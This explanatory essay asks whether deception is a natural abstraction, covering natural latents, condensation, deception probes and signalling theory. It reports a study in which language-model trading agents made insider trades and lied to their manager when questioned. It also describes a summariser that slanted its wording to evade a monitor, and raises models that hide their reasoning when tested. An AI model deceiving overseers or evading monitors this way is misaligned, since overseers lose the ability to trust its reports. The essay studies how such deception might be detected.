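# Whether deception and a model's own goals count as natural abstractions

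## What is the natural abstraction hypothesis, and why ask it about deception?

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. It is the conjecture that the world has compact summaries which many different learning systems, human and artificial, come to use, and that everyday human concepts such as "tree" or "temperature" are among them. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) set out a plan for testing it, with examples mostly from physics and engineering. Safety researchers are interested in a less tangible concept, deception, because they would like to look inside an AI system and tell whether it is deceiving its overseers, the people who train, test or monitor it. That would be much easier if deception, like temperature, were something that many learning systems represent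 in a similar way.

### Gears, gases and the three sub-claims

An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary of a system that keeps whatever bears on distant parts of the world and drops the rest. A steel gear contains an enormous number of vibrating atoms. An engineer who wants to predict the far end of the gearbox can ignore nearly all of that motion and track one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Write X for the full state of the gear, f(X) for its angle, and Y for the state of some distant part of the machine. The angle is a good summary if

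P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

which means that someone who already knows the angle would predict Y no better after learning where every atom is. In real machines the equality holds only approximately. "Distant" can mean later in time as well as further away in space.

A gas shows why such summaries should exist. Wentworth pictures balls bouncing around a sealed box without losing energy. Small uncertainties about their starting positions grow with each collision, until an observer knows nothing useful about where a particular ball is or how fast it moves. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay constant, so what the observer knows about them remains accurate. In a simple gas, energy and particle number together determine the temperature, and adding the volume determines the pressure, so the observer can predict how hard the gas will push on a piston without tracking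 individual molecules.

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three sub-claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.

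AXRP's 2022 interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* uses a water bottle as an everyday example. The bottle contains roughly a mole of particles, but a person needs only about six numbers to describe its position, plus a few more for the lid.

Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. Convergence is closer to a mathematical claim, since the aim is to prove which learners must arrive at which summaries, and later work on "natural latents" attempts such proofs. The Alignment Newsletter's summary, posted under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, describes a follow-up calculation on a randomly wired network of variables. The information shared by two distant regions of 110 variables each had only about three to ten dimensions. This is modest early evidence for abstractability in a toy world, but it has little bearing on human-compatibility,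 because people have no everyday concepts for random networks. Wentworth acknowledged to AXRP that the mathematics did not yet cover which kinds of agent would converge.

Convergence here means that different systems develop similar internal structures, which is a stronger claim than that they behave alike. When a commenter asked whether it would be enough for systems to make the same predictions and recommend the same actions, Wentworth said no, because two systems can behave identically and have very different internal structures. Anyone who hopes to find deceit by looking inside a network depends on this stronger claim, or something close to it.

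### One set of concepts, or several useful ones

John Maxwell, replying to Wentworth's post, separated two versions of the hypothesis. Under the *unique* abstraction hypothesis, there is one natural way to divide up a phenomenon, and we and our AI systems will share it. Under the *useful* abstraction hypothesis, there are compact summaries that predict well, but there may be several, and two minds may settle on different ones. Maxwell thought the unique version was pretty much false, because human brains are nearly identical in design, yet languages, cultures and rival schools within a single science differ in their concepts, and some ancient cultures had no zero. Maxwell was still hopeful that, if there are few enough useful concepts, researchers could have an AI system learn a wide range of them and then pick out the ones that match our own.

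Wentworth answered that the set of available concepts is fixed, though different minds use different ones. Islanders near the equator who never encounter snow may never form the concept, but on this view nobody has an intuitive concept that is only slightly different from snow. Another commenter objected that concepts ought to shift gradually with small changes in a mind's values, senses or training, much as the best way to compress a photograph would. Wentworth replied with the analogy of sorting scattered points into clusters. Different algorithms may find six clusters, three or two, and may disagree a little about the edges, but they do not produce a smooth range of answers between six clusters and one. The analogy helps only where the data fall into clusters, and it is unclear whether examples of deceit do. A further commenter found it more plausible that minds would converge on the concept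 of trees than on justice, since the human idea of justice probably owes a lot to inherited social instincts. Deception might resemble either trees or justice in this respect.

If the unique version is true, a researcher who finds an AI system's concept of deceit has found the human one. If only the useful version is true, the system might classify conduct by a related property, such as whether the listener is likely to check the claim. That property could coincide with deceit in every example the researcher tries but differ from it in later cases, so someone would have to verify that the system's concept matches the human one.

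### Deception, and why researchers look inside

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a concrete case of deception in a simulated trading experiment. Language models managed a firm's portfolio, and each received a public recommendation to hold a stock and private information about an imminent merger. No prompt told the models to trade on that information or to hide it. In one run, Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B bought the shares and sent its manager, Amy, a report that concealed the reason. Amy then asked directly whether it had known about the merger. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it needed "to formulate a deceptive response", then told her that its algorithms had identified strong upward potential. Across seven models, and under instructions that ranged from ethical to ruthless, single agents made the insider trade in 35.4% of runs and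 kept up the deception under questioning in 31.0%. Teams of three agents made the trade in 68.2% of runs and kept up the deception in 62.2%.

Deception here means *strategic deception*, which is systematically trying to cause a false belief in another party in order to bring about some outcome. The wording follows Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), which adapts earlier definitions. An attempt counts even if it fools nobody, and deception can be more or less strategic. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, counts a politician who lies consistently to gain power, but not a pathological liar whose lies serve no coherent end, or a chatbot that flatters users merely because its training data contained flattery. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, likewise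 exclude honest errors, hallucinations and other false statements made without deceptive intent. They also exclude much animal deceit. A stick insect's body fools predators and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but neither acts because of what it expects another creature to believe, as a bluffing poker player does. The traditional definition for humans requires an intention to deceive and knowledge that the belief is false, and Thormann (2026), in *Defining strategic deception*, notes how contested it is to ascribe such states to AI.

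Anyone who could read the trading model's private reasoning would have caught it. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A problem to solve before building a deception detector*, accept that overseers can monitor systems that reason in legible English. They are concerned about a system that hides its reasoning and behaves well whenever it detects a test. Observing such a system's behaviour may not be enough, so researchers turn to the network's internals.

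A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer before it. The activations contain whatever the network has extracted from the input so far, but they are unlabeled. A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activations to detect some property. To build one for deception, the researcher collects transcripts that people have marked as honest or deceptive and records the model's activations h on each. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and a threshold b so that the weighted sum w·h is above b on the deceptive transcripts and below it on the honest ones. The probe flags a new transcript as deceptive if w·h is above b.

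Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes of this kind to study what the middle layers of a network do. Language researchers widely adopted the method, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews later criticisms of it, including that probes show only correlation. A probe can detect information that a network contains but doesn't use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

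A deception probe will therefore work beyond its training examples only if, as Smith and colleagues point out, something consistent happens inside the model across different cases of deceit. The natural abstraction hypothesis would give a reason to expect this consistency, if deceit is among the things it covers. Wentworth told AXRP that, if the hypothesis holds, researchers should be able to look inside neural networks and find representations of natural abstractions. Angelou and Smith object that researchers working on detectors often assume there is an internal variable matching the mental state, when there may be none. People also decide which transcripts count as deceptive, and if their boundary matches nothing regular in the network, the probe will detect a stand-in instead, such as a nervous tone or the topic of money.

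### Three things the question can mean

The question "Is deception a natural abstraction?" can be about a model's *concept of deception*, which it uses to recognise and predict deceit in any agent. Onyame and colleagues relied on such a concept when they had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each trade and report and judge whether the report was deceptive. In this case, the question is whether GPT-OSS-120B sorts the reports by the same concept a human reader would use.

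It can also be a question about *self-description*, in which a model applies the concept to its own conduct. The trading model did this when it called its planned reply to Amy deceptive.

Or the question can be about the *inner state of deceiving*, meaning whatever is regularly present inside the trading model when it deceives. There may be no such state, and if there is one, the model need not have a word for it. The experiment's measures are based on what the agents did and wrote, so they can't show whether such a state exists. A deception probe has to find this state.

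Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that earlier researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model did this by reflex rather than by planning it. A language model in that position might easily recognise someone else's slanted summary as deceptive but never apply the word to its own. Angelou and Smith accordingly list modelling oneself and modelling other people as separate capabilities, though they expect a system that improves at one to improve at the other.

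A model's description of itself is also weak evidence of its inner state. When the trading model wrote that it needed a deceptive response, it was producing text in a fictional scenario, and language models readily play parts. Smith and colleagues cite the original version of this scenario among set-ups where it is unclear whether a model is trying to deceive anyone or is treating the story as an instruction to play a deceitful character. Even if the model sincerely and accurately labelled its response as deceptive, that would not establish that the same pattern of activations appears when it deceives in another setting and for another purpose.

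Human lie detection also shows the gap between having a concept of deception and being in a detectable internal state while deceiving. Interrogation works, to the extent that it does, because people tend to be stressed when they lie. A calm liar lacks that stress but still knows what a lie is and privately admits to telling one. An opossum's body presumably enters much the same state each time it plays dead, yet nobody credits it with a concept of deceit. So showing that language models judge other agents' lies as people do would be encouraging evidence that they share our concept of deception, but it would leave an overseer unsure whether a probe will fire when the model itself is lying. That evidence would bear on the probe if the model represented its own deceit with the same concept it uses for everyone else's, which would have to be shown separately.

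Sharing a concept is also different from sharing a goal. Two chess players can see the same threats and weak pawns but want opposite results. In the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argued similarly that an AI system with a precise specification of "strawberry on a plate" would really put a strawberry on a plate, but might still take over the world in the process. A model that better understands what people count as deception is even better able to avoid looking deceptive. The trading model's answer to Amy was plausible because it matched what a manager would expect an honest trader to say.

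## Under what conditions is a concept guaranteed to carry over between two minds?

Two minds can make exactly the same predictions and still have nothing in common internally, a difficulty that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In practice, concepts do seem to carry over. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the likely meanings before hearing it, and engineers can graft parts of one neural network onto another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a pair of conditions that guarantee one mind's concept can be recovered from another's, and proves that no weaker conditions are enough without further assumptions about the two minds.

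### Alice, Bob and the two conditions

Alice and Bob are idealised reasoners who hold their beliefs as probabilities. Each has a model of the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated pockets of gas in a container, each described down to the last molecule. Both models assign the same probability to every combination of states of X₁ and X₂, though the agents may disagree about other things. Each model also represents a concept as a latent variable, which is a quantity the agent infers rather than observes. These assumptions alone don't guarantee that Alice's latent resembles Bob's.

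Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's latent, Λ, to account for everything that the two parts have to do with each other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

This condition, called *mediation*, means that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. For example, the bias of a die mediates between its rolls. A run of sixes gives someone who doesn't know the bias more reason to expect another six, but someone who knows the bias can't predict the next roll any better by looking at past ones.

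The other condition, *redundancy*, is that either part alone is enough to recover the latent. For some functions f₁ and f₂,

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant in this sense, because any small patch of the bicycle reveals it. But the colour may well fail to mediate between the patches, because they also share the same lighting. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two pockets of the gas give the same reading, and molecular collisions scramble everything else so thoroughly that, given the temperature, the details of one pocket don't help predict those of the other.

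Few real cases satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits how far a latent falls short. The redundancy error, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after someone has seen only one of the two parts. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known.

### A mediator fixes whatever is redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ′ is redundant across them, then anyone who knows the value of Λ can work out the value of Λ′. Their intuition is that information can get from X₁ to X₂ only through the mediator. X₁ and X₂ each contain all of Λ′, so all of it must have passed through Λ.

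The exact case also has a short proof. Suppose Bob knows Λ. X₁ and X₂ are then independent for him by mediation, and f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always agree by redundancy. Two independent quantities can be certain to agree only if neither can vary, so f₁(X₁) has just one possible value given Λ. That value is Λ′, so Bob also knows Λ′.

The translation result follows. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. This holds for any mediator, so Alice doesn't need to know anything else about Bob's latent. The reverse isn't guaranteed. Bob's latent might combine the temperature with the position of one particular molecule, which Alice's latent wouldn't determine. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit. The one-way guarantee is already useful for overseeing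 an AI system, with the human as Alice and the system as Bob, because it means the human's concept can be recovered from the system's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. The guarantee must hold for any mediator Bob uses. He could use the complete state of X₁, which counts as a mediator because X₁ is trivially independent of X₂ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's, so in this case it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of each of them separately, which is the redundancy condition.

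The converse is weaker than it sounds as a claim about real minds, because the theorem doesn't limit how inefficient Bob can be. The guarantee therefore has to cover a Bob who memorises a pocket of gas molecule by molecule, even though he hardly has concepts at all and no physical learner has enough memory to do this. More concepts might be guaranteed to carry over between learners with limited memory, and a concept may carry over even without a guarantee. So if deceit turned out not to be a natural latent, AI systems might still have the human concept of it.

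### Two thousand flips of a biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times (batch X₁) and notes the median result, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips (batch X₂). The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, since the flips are independent once she knows it. The median is approximately redundant, because both batches will have the same median unless the coin is nearly fair.

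The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the first batch's median for someone who has seen only the second batch. It is 0.058 bits, which is close to a rough estimate. A thousand flips are enough to estimate a coin's bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only for coins within 0.03 of fair. These make up about 6% of the possibilities, and the uncertainty for each is about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

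For two observables, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the redundant latent, given the mediator, by the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. Before Carol flips anything, there is one full bit of uncertainty about the median, so knowing the bias removes most of it.

Whether such an error is small depends on the concept. A yes/no fact that holds in one case out of a hundred has only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so a bound of 0.12 bits would hold even if Bob's latent contained no information about it. The theorem needs much tighter conditions to guarantee anything about rare events, such as the occasional lie from a mostly honest system.

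Carol's median is redundant but not natural, because knowing that heads won the first batch doesn't reveal whether it won by 10 flips or by 900, which matters for predicting the second. The bias mediates perfectly but isn't exactly redundant. Both batches lead to nearly the same estimate of it, but no finite number of flips reveals its exact value. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also use a looser kind of natural latent, called "stochastic", which requires only that someone who has seen one part learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other part.

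A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post from August 2025, offered an everyday example. Room temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. Suppose that once we know the temperature, neither sign helps to predict the other, and that once we have seen one sign, the other adds almost nothing about the temperature. Either sign then determines a coarser variable, roughly whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs, though not the exact temperature. This works only if the two signs change at about the same temperature.

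The post contained a proof that a coarser variable of this kind always exists, with errors not much worse than those of the stochastic latent. One step was invalid, so the claim became a conjecture again. By January 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* had reported that the conjecture held when the errors were exactly zero and that a long search had found no counterexample. A new proof followed in August 2026, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, and further work has since reduced this bound to 96.

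If a stochastic latent has a total error of a thousandth of a bit, the original bound allows the corresponding coarse variable an error of 1.8 bits, which is more information than any yes/no concept contains. A bound of 96 times the latent's error limits this to at most about 0.1 bits. Numerical searches suggest that the true factor is close to 2.

### When there is no natural latent

Some pairs of observables, X₁ and X₂, have no natural latent. In the exact case, Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if some feature of X₁ always matches some feature of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of that feature is known. Two parts of a gas come close to satisfying this because their temperatures always match and chaos removes the other connections. A system that develops over time can also satisfy it if some quantity persists while everything else gets scrambled. That quantity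 is then a natural latent between the earlier and later states.

The guarantee can fail for two coins that usually agree. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip, and let X₂ be a second coin that shows the same side 90% of the time. All four combinations can occur, so no feature of one coin is certain to match a feature of the other. Allowing approximate matches doesn't help much. Using X₁ itself as the latent gives perfect mediation but leaves someone who sees only X₂ with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent. Using a constant latent gives perfect redundancy but leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained.

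Alice could model these coins with X₁ as her latent and Bob could use X₂. They would make identical predictions, and both latents would mediate between the coins, but neither person could work out the other's latent with certainty. This is a simple case of Quine's problem, because two minds can agree on every prediction and still divide the world up differently when it contains only a loose correlation.

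The theorem also requires the agents to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. A person and an AI system could meet this requirement for ordinary events but fail it wherever the system detects regularities that the person misses.

### Objections to the earlier theorems

Wentworth published theorems about abstraction for several years before the 2025 paper. Several people who liked the general idea criticized the mathematics, but some of their objections no longer apply.

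One objection was that the theorems concerned infinite limits. An early result, the Telephone theorem, described which information survives passing through an infinitely long chain of intermediate systems. Critics pointed out that useful concepts work over limited distances. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but not in another galaxy. Another critic spent many hours with Wentworth trying to apply a related theorem to everyday objects such as windows. The theorem needed infinitely many variables, and the critic objected that there are only finitely many windows. In one example, the infinite case was not the limit of the finite ones. Wentworth accepted that finite cases had proved harder than expected. The 2025 theorems avoid this problem because they need only two observables and come with explicit error bounds. They also have complete proofs, whereas some of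 the earlier claims had only sketches.

The 2025 paper does much less to answer another of the critics' objections, that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. The critics imagined two particles that are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. The side can be told from either particle's position, so it is redundant. But a physicist could describe the same pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The side can't be told from the distance, so under this description it is no longer redundant.

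Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some divisions over others. Causes act locally, and a creature's senses deliver information about one patch of space at a time, so, he argued, no sensible mind would use variables that mix several distant patches. One of the critics was unconvinced, because physicists often use centres of mass. In the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to split what they observe into X₁ and X₂. The assumption is explicit, but it doesn't solve the problem. The choice of split can greatly change the theorem's error bound. In their own examples, the bound is poor if we treat 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate observables, and much better if we treat them as two batches of 500. Locality is also less help when the observables are parts of an agent's conduct, such as statements and actions, than when they are lumps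 of matter.

The critic who asked about windows also had a more basic objection, which was that another of Wentworth's theorems assumes a compact summary exists when that is what needs explaining. The hope was that everyday concepts would be as inescapable for any mind as the standard formula for predicting a gas molecule's distant future from the average energy. Even a superintelligence can't improve on that formula without simulating the whole gas exactly. The 2025 paper gives a test for whether a natural latent exists, at least in the exact case, but no general explanation of why natural latents should exist so often.

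This critic suspected that a definition loose enough to admit windows would also admit a vast number of other things, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which of them it pays attention to. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally against this. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. Both points are plausible, but neither is a theorem about learning, and neither determines which pairs of observables a system will connect.

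Critics also noted that Wentworth had run few experiments despite treating the hypothesis as largely empirical. Wentworth mentioned some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and said the priority was to find the right theory rather than an impressive defence of it. The 2025 paper reports no new experiments on trained networks and relies on other people's work for evidence that minds converge in practice.

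### A translation can exist and still be out of reach

The theorem shows that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, so a rule for translating Bob's latent into Alice's must exist. The theorem does not limit how complicated that rule is or how long it would take to find.

The critics illustrated this with cryptography. Some scrambling functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so by Wentworth and Lorell's measures it determines the original perfectly, yet someone who has only the scrambled version can't read it. Wentworth agreed entirely with this criticism and named the encoding of abstractions as a main focus of the work at the time. The theorems published in 2025 are still purely about information, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must do "the hard work"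 of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

Even a translation far simpler than a cipher can defeat a probe. Suppose that Bob's latent consists of two yes/no values, and Alice's concept applies exactly when the two differ. Bob's latent then determines Alice's by a simple rule. But if each of Bob's values is a single activation in a network, no linear probe can detect whether the two differ. A researcher whose probe failed might wrongly conclude that the network lacked the concept.

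So even if deceit met both conditions perfectly, the theorem alone would not show that a linear probe can find it. That requires evidence about how networks represent information. The informal argument about narrow channels offers some encouragement, since pressure to be efficient could lead a network to keep useful quantities in accessible form, but how far it does so is an empirical question.

### Condensation, a rival theory

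Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* addresses the same problem from a different starting point. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the analogy of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and clerks answer them from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. For each visitor, the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of that visitor's questions. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched, regardless of how much thinking the clerks have to do.

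Suppose a clerk answers visitors' questions by fetching the notebooks tagged with each question. If two answers both depend on differential equations, it is more efficient to put the equations in a separate notebook tagged with both questions. Otherwise, the clerk has to fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks both. Minimising retrieval therefore separates knowledge into meaningful pieces. Ordinary data compression minimises the total length instead, which can leave the contents as an unreadable blob.

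*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin selects a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two options, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. This makes four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word's choice within it. If we store each word whole, at two bits each, a question about the first two words requires four bits, even though those words contain only three bits between them because they share a topic. If we store the topic once, tagged with all three words, the same question requires exactly three. If we tag the topic with only the second and third words, the question requires four again, because the first word needs its own copy of the topic.

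The amount of stored material needed to answer a set of questions can't be less than the information in the answers. A *perfect* condensation reaches this minimum for every possible set of questions. Eisenstat proved that, given two perfect condensations of the same data, the material stored in either one under a set of tags, taken together with everything stored under broader sets, determines the corresponding material in the other. Weaker versions of the theorem cover nearly perfect condensations.

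*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) relates the two theories. A natural latent can be turned into a condensation by storing it under every observation at once, though this doubles the error. The theorem that two natural latents determine each other then becomes a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Conversely, a good condensation yields a latent for any group of observations, but a weaker one that may take all but one of the observations to recover. Condensation's main advantage is that it handles many concepts at several levels of generality, as a model of the world must, whereas a natural latent is a single undivided variable.

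Demski notes that some data has no good condensation, even approximately, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, so it doesn't show that anybody can find a translation, even when one exists. The rule about fetching every tagged notebook is also hard to justify except by the theorems it makes possible.

Eisenstat has since studied looser conditions for agreement in *Research directions in condensation* (2026). The paper describes cases where two minds' concepts pair off one to one, provided that the concepts within each mind bear on sufficiently different sets of observations. Without that condition, a small set of one mind's concepts still pins down each concept of the other. Eisenstat's example is a random walk, a path in which every step goes up or down by chance. Two observers might each summarise it by noting its height at certain moments, then at moments in between,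 and so on, but choose different moments. None of their concepts, which here are the recorded heights, will match exactly, but a few of one observer's heights give a good idea of any single height recorded by the other.

John Maxwell distinguished the view that minds share one natural set of concepts from the view that they choose among several useful sets. This case falls between the two, because the sets differ but one can easily be translated into the other. A researcher who expects a network to represent a human concept with a single variable might find it spread over three or four.

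Kirchner made the first attempt to apply condensation to language models, using a very small network and GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Eisenstat's theory includes no method for finding a good condensation, so Kirchner used existing techniques to extract candidate concepts from the models' activations and scored them by retrieval cost. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that are mostly switched off, got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories. When the shared fact was which of 50 words had appeared earlier, principal component analysis, an older statistical technique, scored better. The sparse autoencoder had used its few features for individual words, while principal component analysis split the whole list into broad groups.

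These results show that the score can rank methods sensibly. Kirchner had not yet tested the agreement theorem, which is the part relevant to natural abstractions. One such test would check whether two separately trained autoencoders arrive at the same concepts under the same tags.

On random stretches of web text, every method scored about the same as storing each word separately. Kirchner doesn't conclude from this that web text lacks shared concepts. The tags in these experiments referred to positions, such as "third word", and random passages have little in common position by position. Tags for phrases or clauses might have given a different result. Like natural latents, condensation requires someone to decide what the separate observations are before applying the mathematics, and it is far from obvious how to do that for lying.

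## Is deception a pattern that any observer of agents would pick out?

The best argument that any observer of agents would pick out deception starts from prediction. Capuchin monkeys give a quick series of hiccups to warn of a dangerous predator on the ground. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) describes experiments in which Wheeler put banana pieces on feeding platforms, and some monkeys gave this alarm to scare others away from the food. Nearly all of these false alarms came from subordinate monkeys trying to steal from dominant ones. The false alarms made nearby dominant monkeys flee about 40% of the time.

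Even an observer with no interest in monkeys' welfare would benefit from noticing when they deceive each other. A subordinate monkey's hiccup alarm call is weaker evidence of a predator when the monkey is beside a dominant one's banana than when there is no food around. Keeping track of deception also helps with used-car sellers and rival firms. Wherever agents with differing interests exchange signals, some can gain by misleading others, and an observer who tracks who misleads whom will predict better. If so, very different minds have a reason to form the concept of deception, whatever they think of lying.

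The argument needs a definition of "misleading" that doesn't just rely on human judgement. Philosophers and biologists have looked for one in signalling theory.

### How can a signal be false?

The philosopher David Lewis introduced *sender-receiver games* in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. The payoffs depend on the state and the act. In one of Skyrms and Barrett's examples, a husband phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet. Both gain if he brings an umbrella only when he needs it. Any sound could serve as the signal for rain, and it comes to mean rain once the couple use it consistently. Either conversation or natural selection can establish such a convention, so the theory applies even to bacteria.

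In the simplest version of the theory, a signal's meaning is the way it shifts the receiver's probabilities. Brian Skyrms measured the information that a signal M carries in favour of a state S as

log₂ P(S | M) − log₂ P(S),

which is positive if the signal makes the state more likely. But if a signal means whatever it makes likely, it is hard to see how it could ever be false.

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* illustrates the puzzle with fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that approach. Suppose a male *Photinus* enters an area that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and neither with probability 1/2. Before the mimicry evolves, a flash always comes from a mate. The first mimic's flash therefore lowers the probability the male assigns to a predator being there from 1/6 to 0, even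 though one is.

Natural selection may eventually adjust the males' responses to the mimicry. A flash then indicates a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. The mimic's flash now raises the probability of a predator, and the male's expectations are accurate. On this reading, the flash means "mate or predator", which is always true, but the predators still catch males.

The flash is still deceptive under Skyrms's own 2010 definition. A signal is misleading if it raises the probability of any false state or lowers the probability of the true one. It is deceptive if the sender also uses it systematically and gains at the receiver's expense. The mimic's flash raises the probability of a mate when there is none, so it qualifies.

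Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, objected that this definition includes too much. If a ball is under one of three cups, someone who lifts the third and finds nothing raises the probability of each remaining cup from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so the probability of a false state has gone up, but the person has learned something and nobody has misled them. Fallis and Lewis counted a signal as misleading only if it made the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They accepted the awkward result that the mimic's flash stops being deceptive once the males have adapted, and called the flash merely sneaky in that case.

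Deception can persist even under this stricter test. In a game that Fallis and Lewis adapt from Skyrms, females are land-dwelling, amphibious or aquatic, with equal probability, and males choose where to mate. Land-dwelling and amphibious females both want to mate on the beach. If males could tell these two types apart, they would do slightly better mating with land-dwelling females on dry land and amphibious females in the water. But each of the two types gives its own signal only 7/9 of the time and the other's signal 2/9 of the time. This leaves a male who receives either signal too unsure of the female's type to do better than the beach, so he chooses the beach, as she wants. When an amphibious female gives the land-dweller's signal, the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so males keep responding to the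 signals even though some of them mislead.

### Separating what a signal means from what it indicates

Skyrms and Barrett propose that a signal gets its meaning from situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. "Wolf" means wolf because people shout it when they need help, and it would keep that meaning if pranksters became more common. The firefly's flash likewise means "I am a receptive *Photinus* female", so it is false whenever a *Photuris* gives it, however well the males have adapted. The proposal does not cover signals that have no common-interest use.

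Shea et al. look instead at why both sides keep using a signal in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*. In one of their models, high-quality males always give a costly display and low-quality males sometimes do. Females accept a displaying male half the time, but they benefit only if he is high-quality. High quality is the one state in which the female's response leaves both sides better off than without signalling, so the display means that the male is high-quality. It is false when a low-quality male gives it. Shea et al. call this deception if the female accepts him and attempted deception if she doesn't.

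Skyrms and Barrett applied this method to the fireflies and found that it gives the flash the same meaning as their own method does. Fallis and Lewis also changed their verdict in a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, which offers a new account of meaning under which mimicry does mislead. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence that other minds would see the same pattern, because the philosophers already shared the human concept of deception and several of them designed their theories to fit examples like the firefly.

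The mimicry's dependence on the mating signal is better evidence. If the mates stopped flashing, males would have no reason to approach a flash and the mimicry would stop working, whereas the mating signal would work better without the mimics. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* compares a lie to a hole, which can't exist without some material around it. To predict what happens when either population grows or shrinks, an observer needs to know which use of the flash depends on the other, even if the observer has no word for lying.

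The category's boundary is less certain. A commenter on the same post imagined a population that is 49% good and 51% evil, in which everyone tells the truth except a group of evil liars who make up 2% of the population. When a stranger claims to be good, the listener's probability that the stranger is good rises from 49% to 96%. Suppose the stranger is an evil liar. If the listener distinguishes only good people from evil ones, the probability of the true category, "evil", has fallen from 51% to 4%. If the listener distinguishes good people, honest evil people and evil liars, the probability of the true category, "evil liar", has risen from 2% to 4%. Under a definition based on the probability of the true state, the same lie would therefore be misleading with two categories but not with three. Critics of Wentworth's earlier theorems raised the same kind of problem about particles.

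Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, found a different difficulty in the mating game. He considered a compromise exactly halfway between the best arrangement for the females and the best one for the males. In this compromise, the females send some signals that benefit them and are misleading by both Skyrms's test and the stricter one. Martínez doesn't dispute that such signals may count as deceptive, but he argues that we can't infer exploitation from individual signals without looking at the whole arrangement. The compromise isn't stable, since self-interested players would drift away from it, but it shows that a signal can be misleading and benefit its sender even when it is part of a fair bargain.

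### Deception without intention

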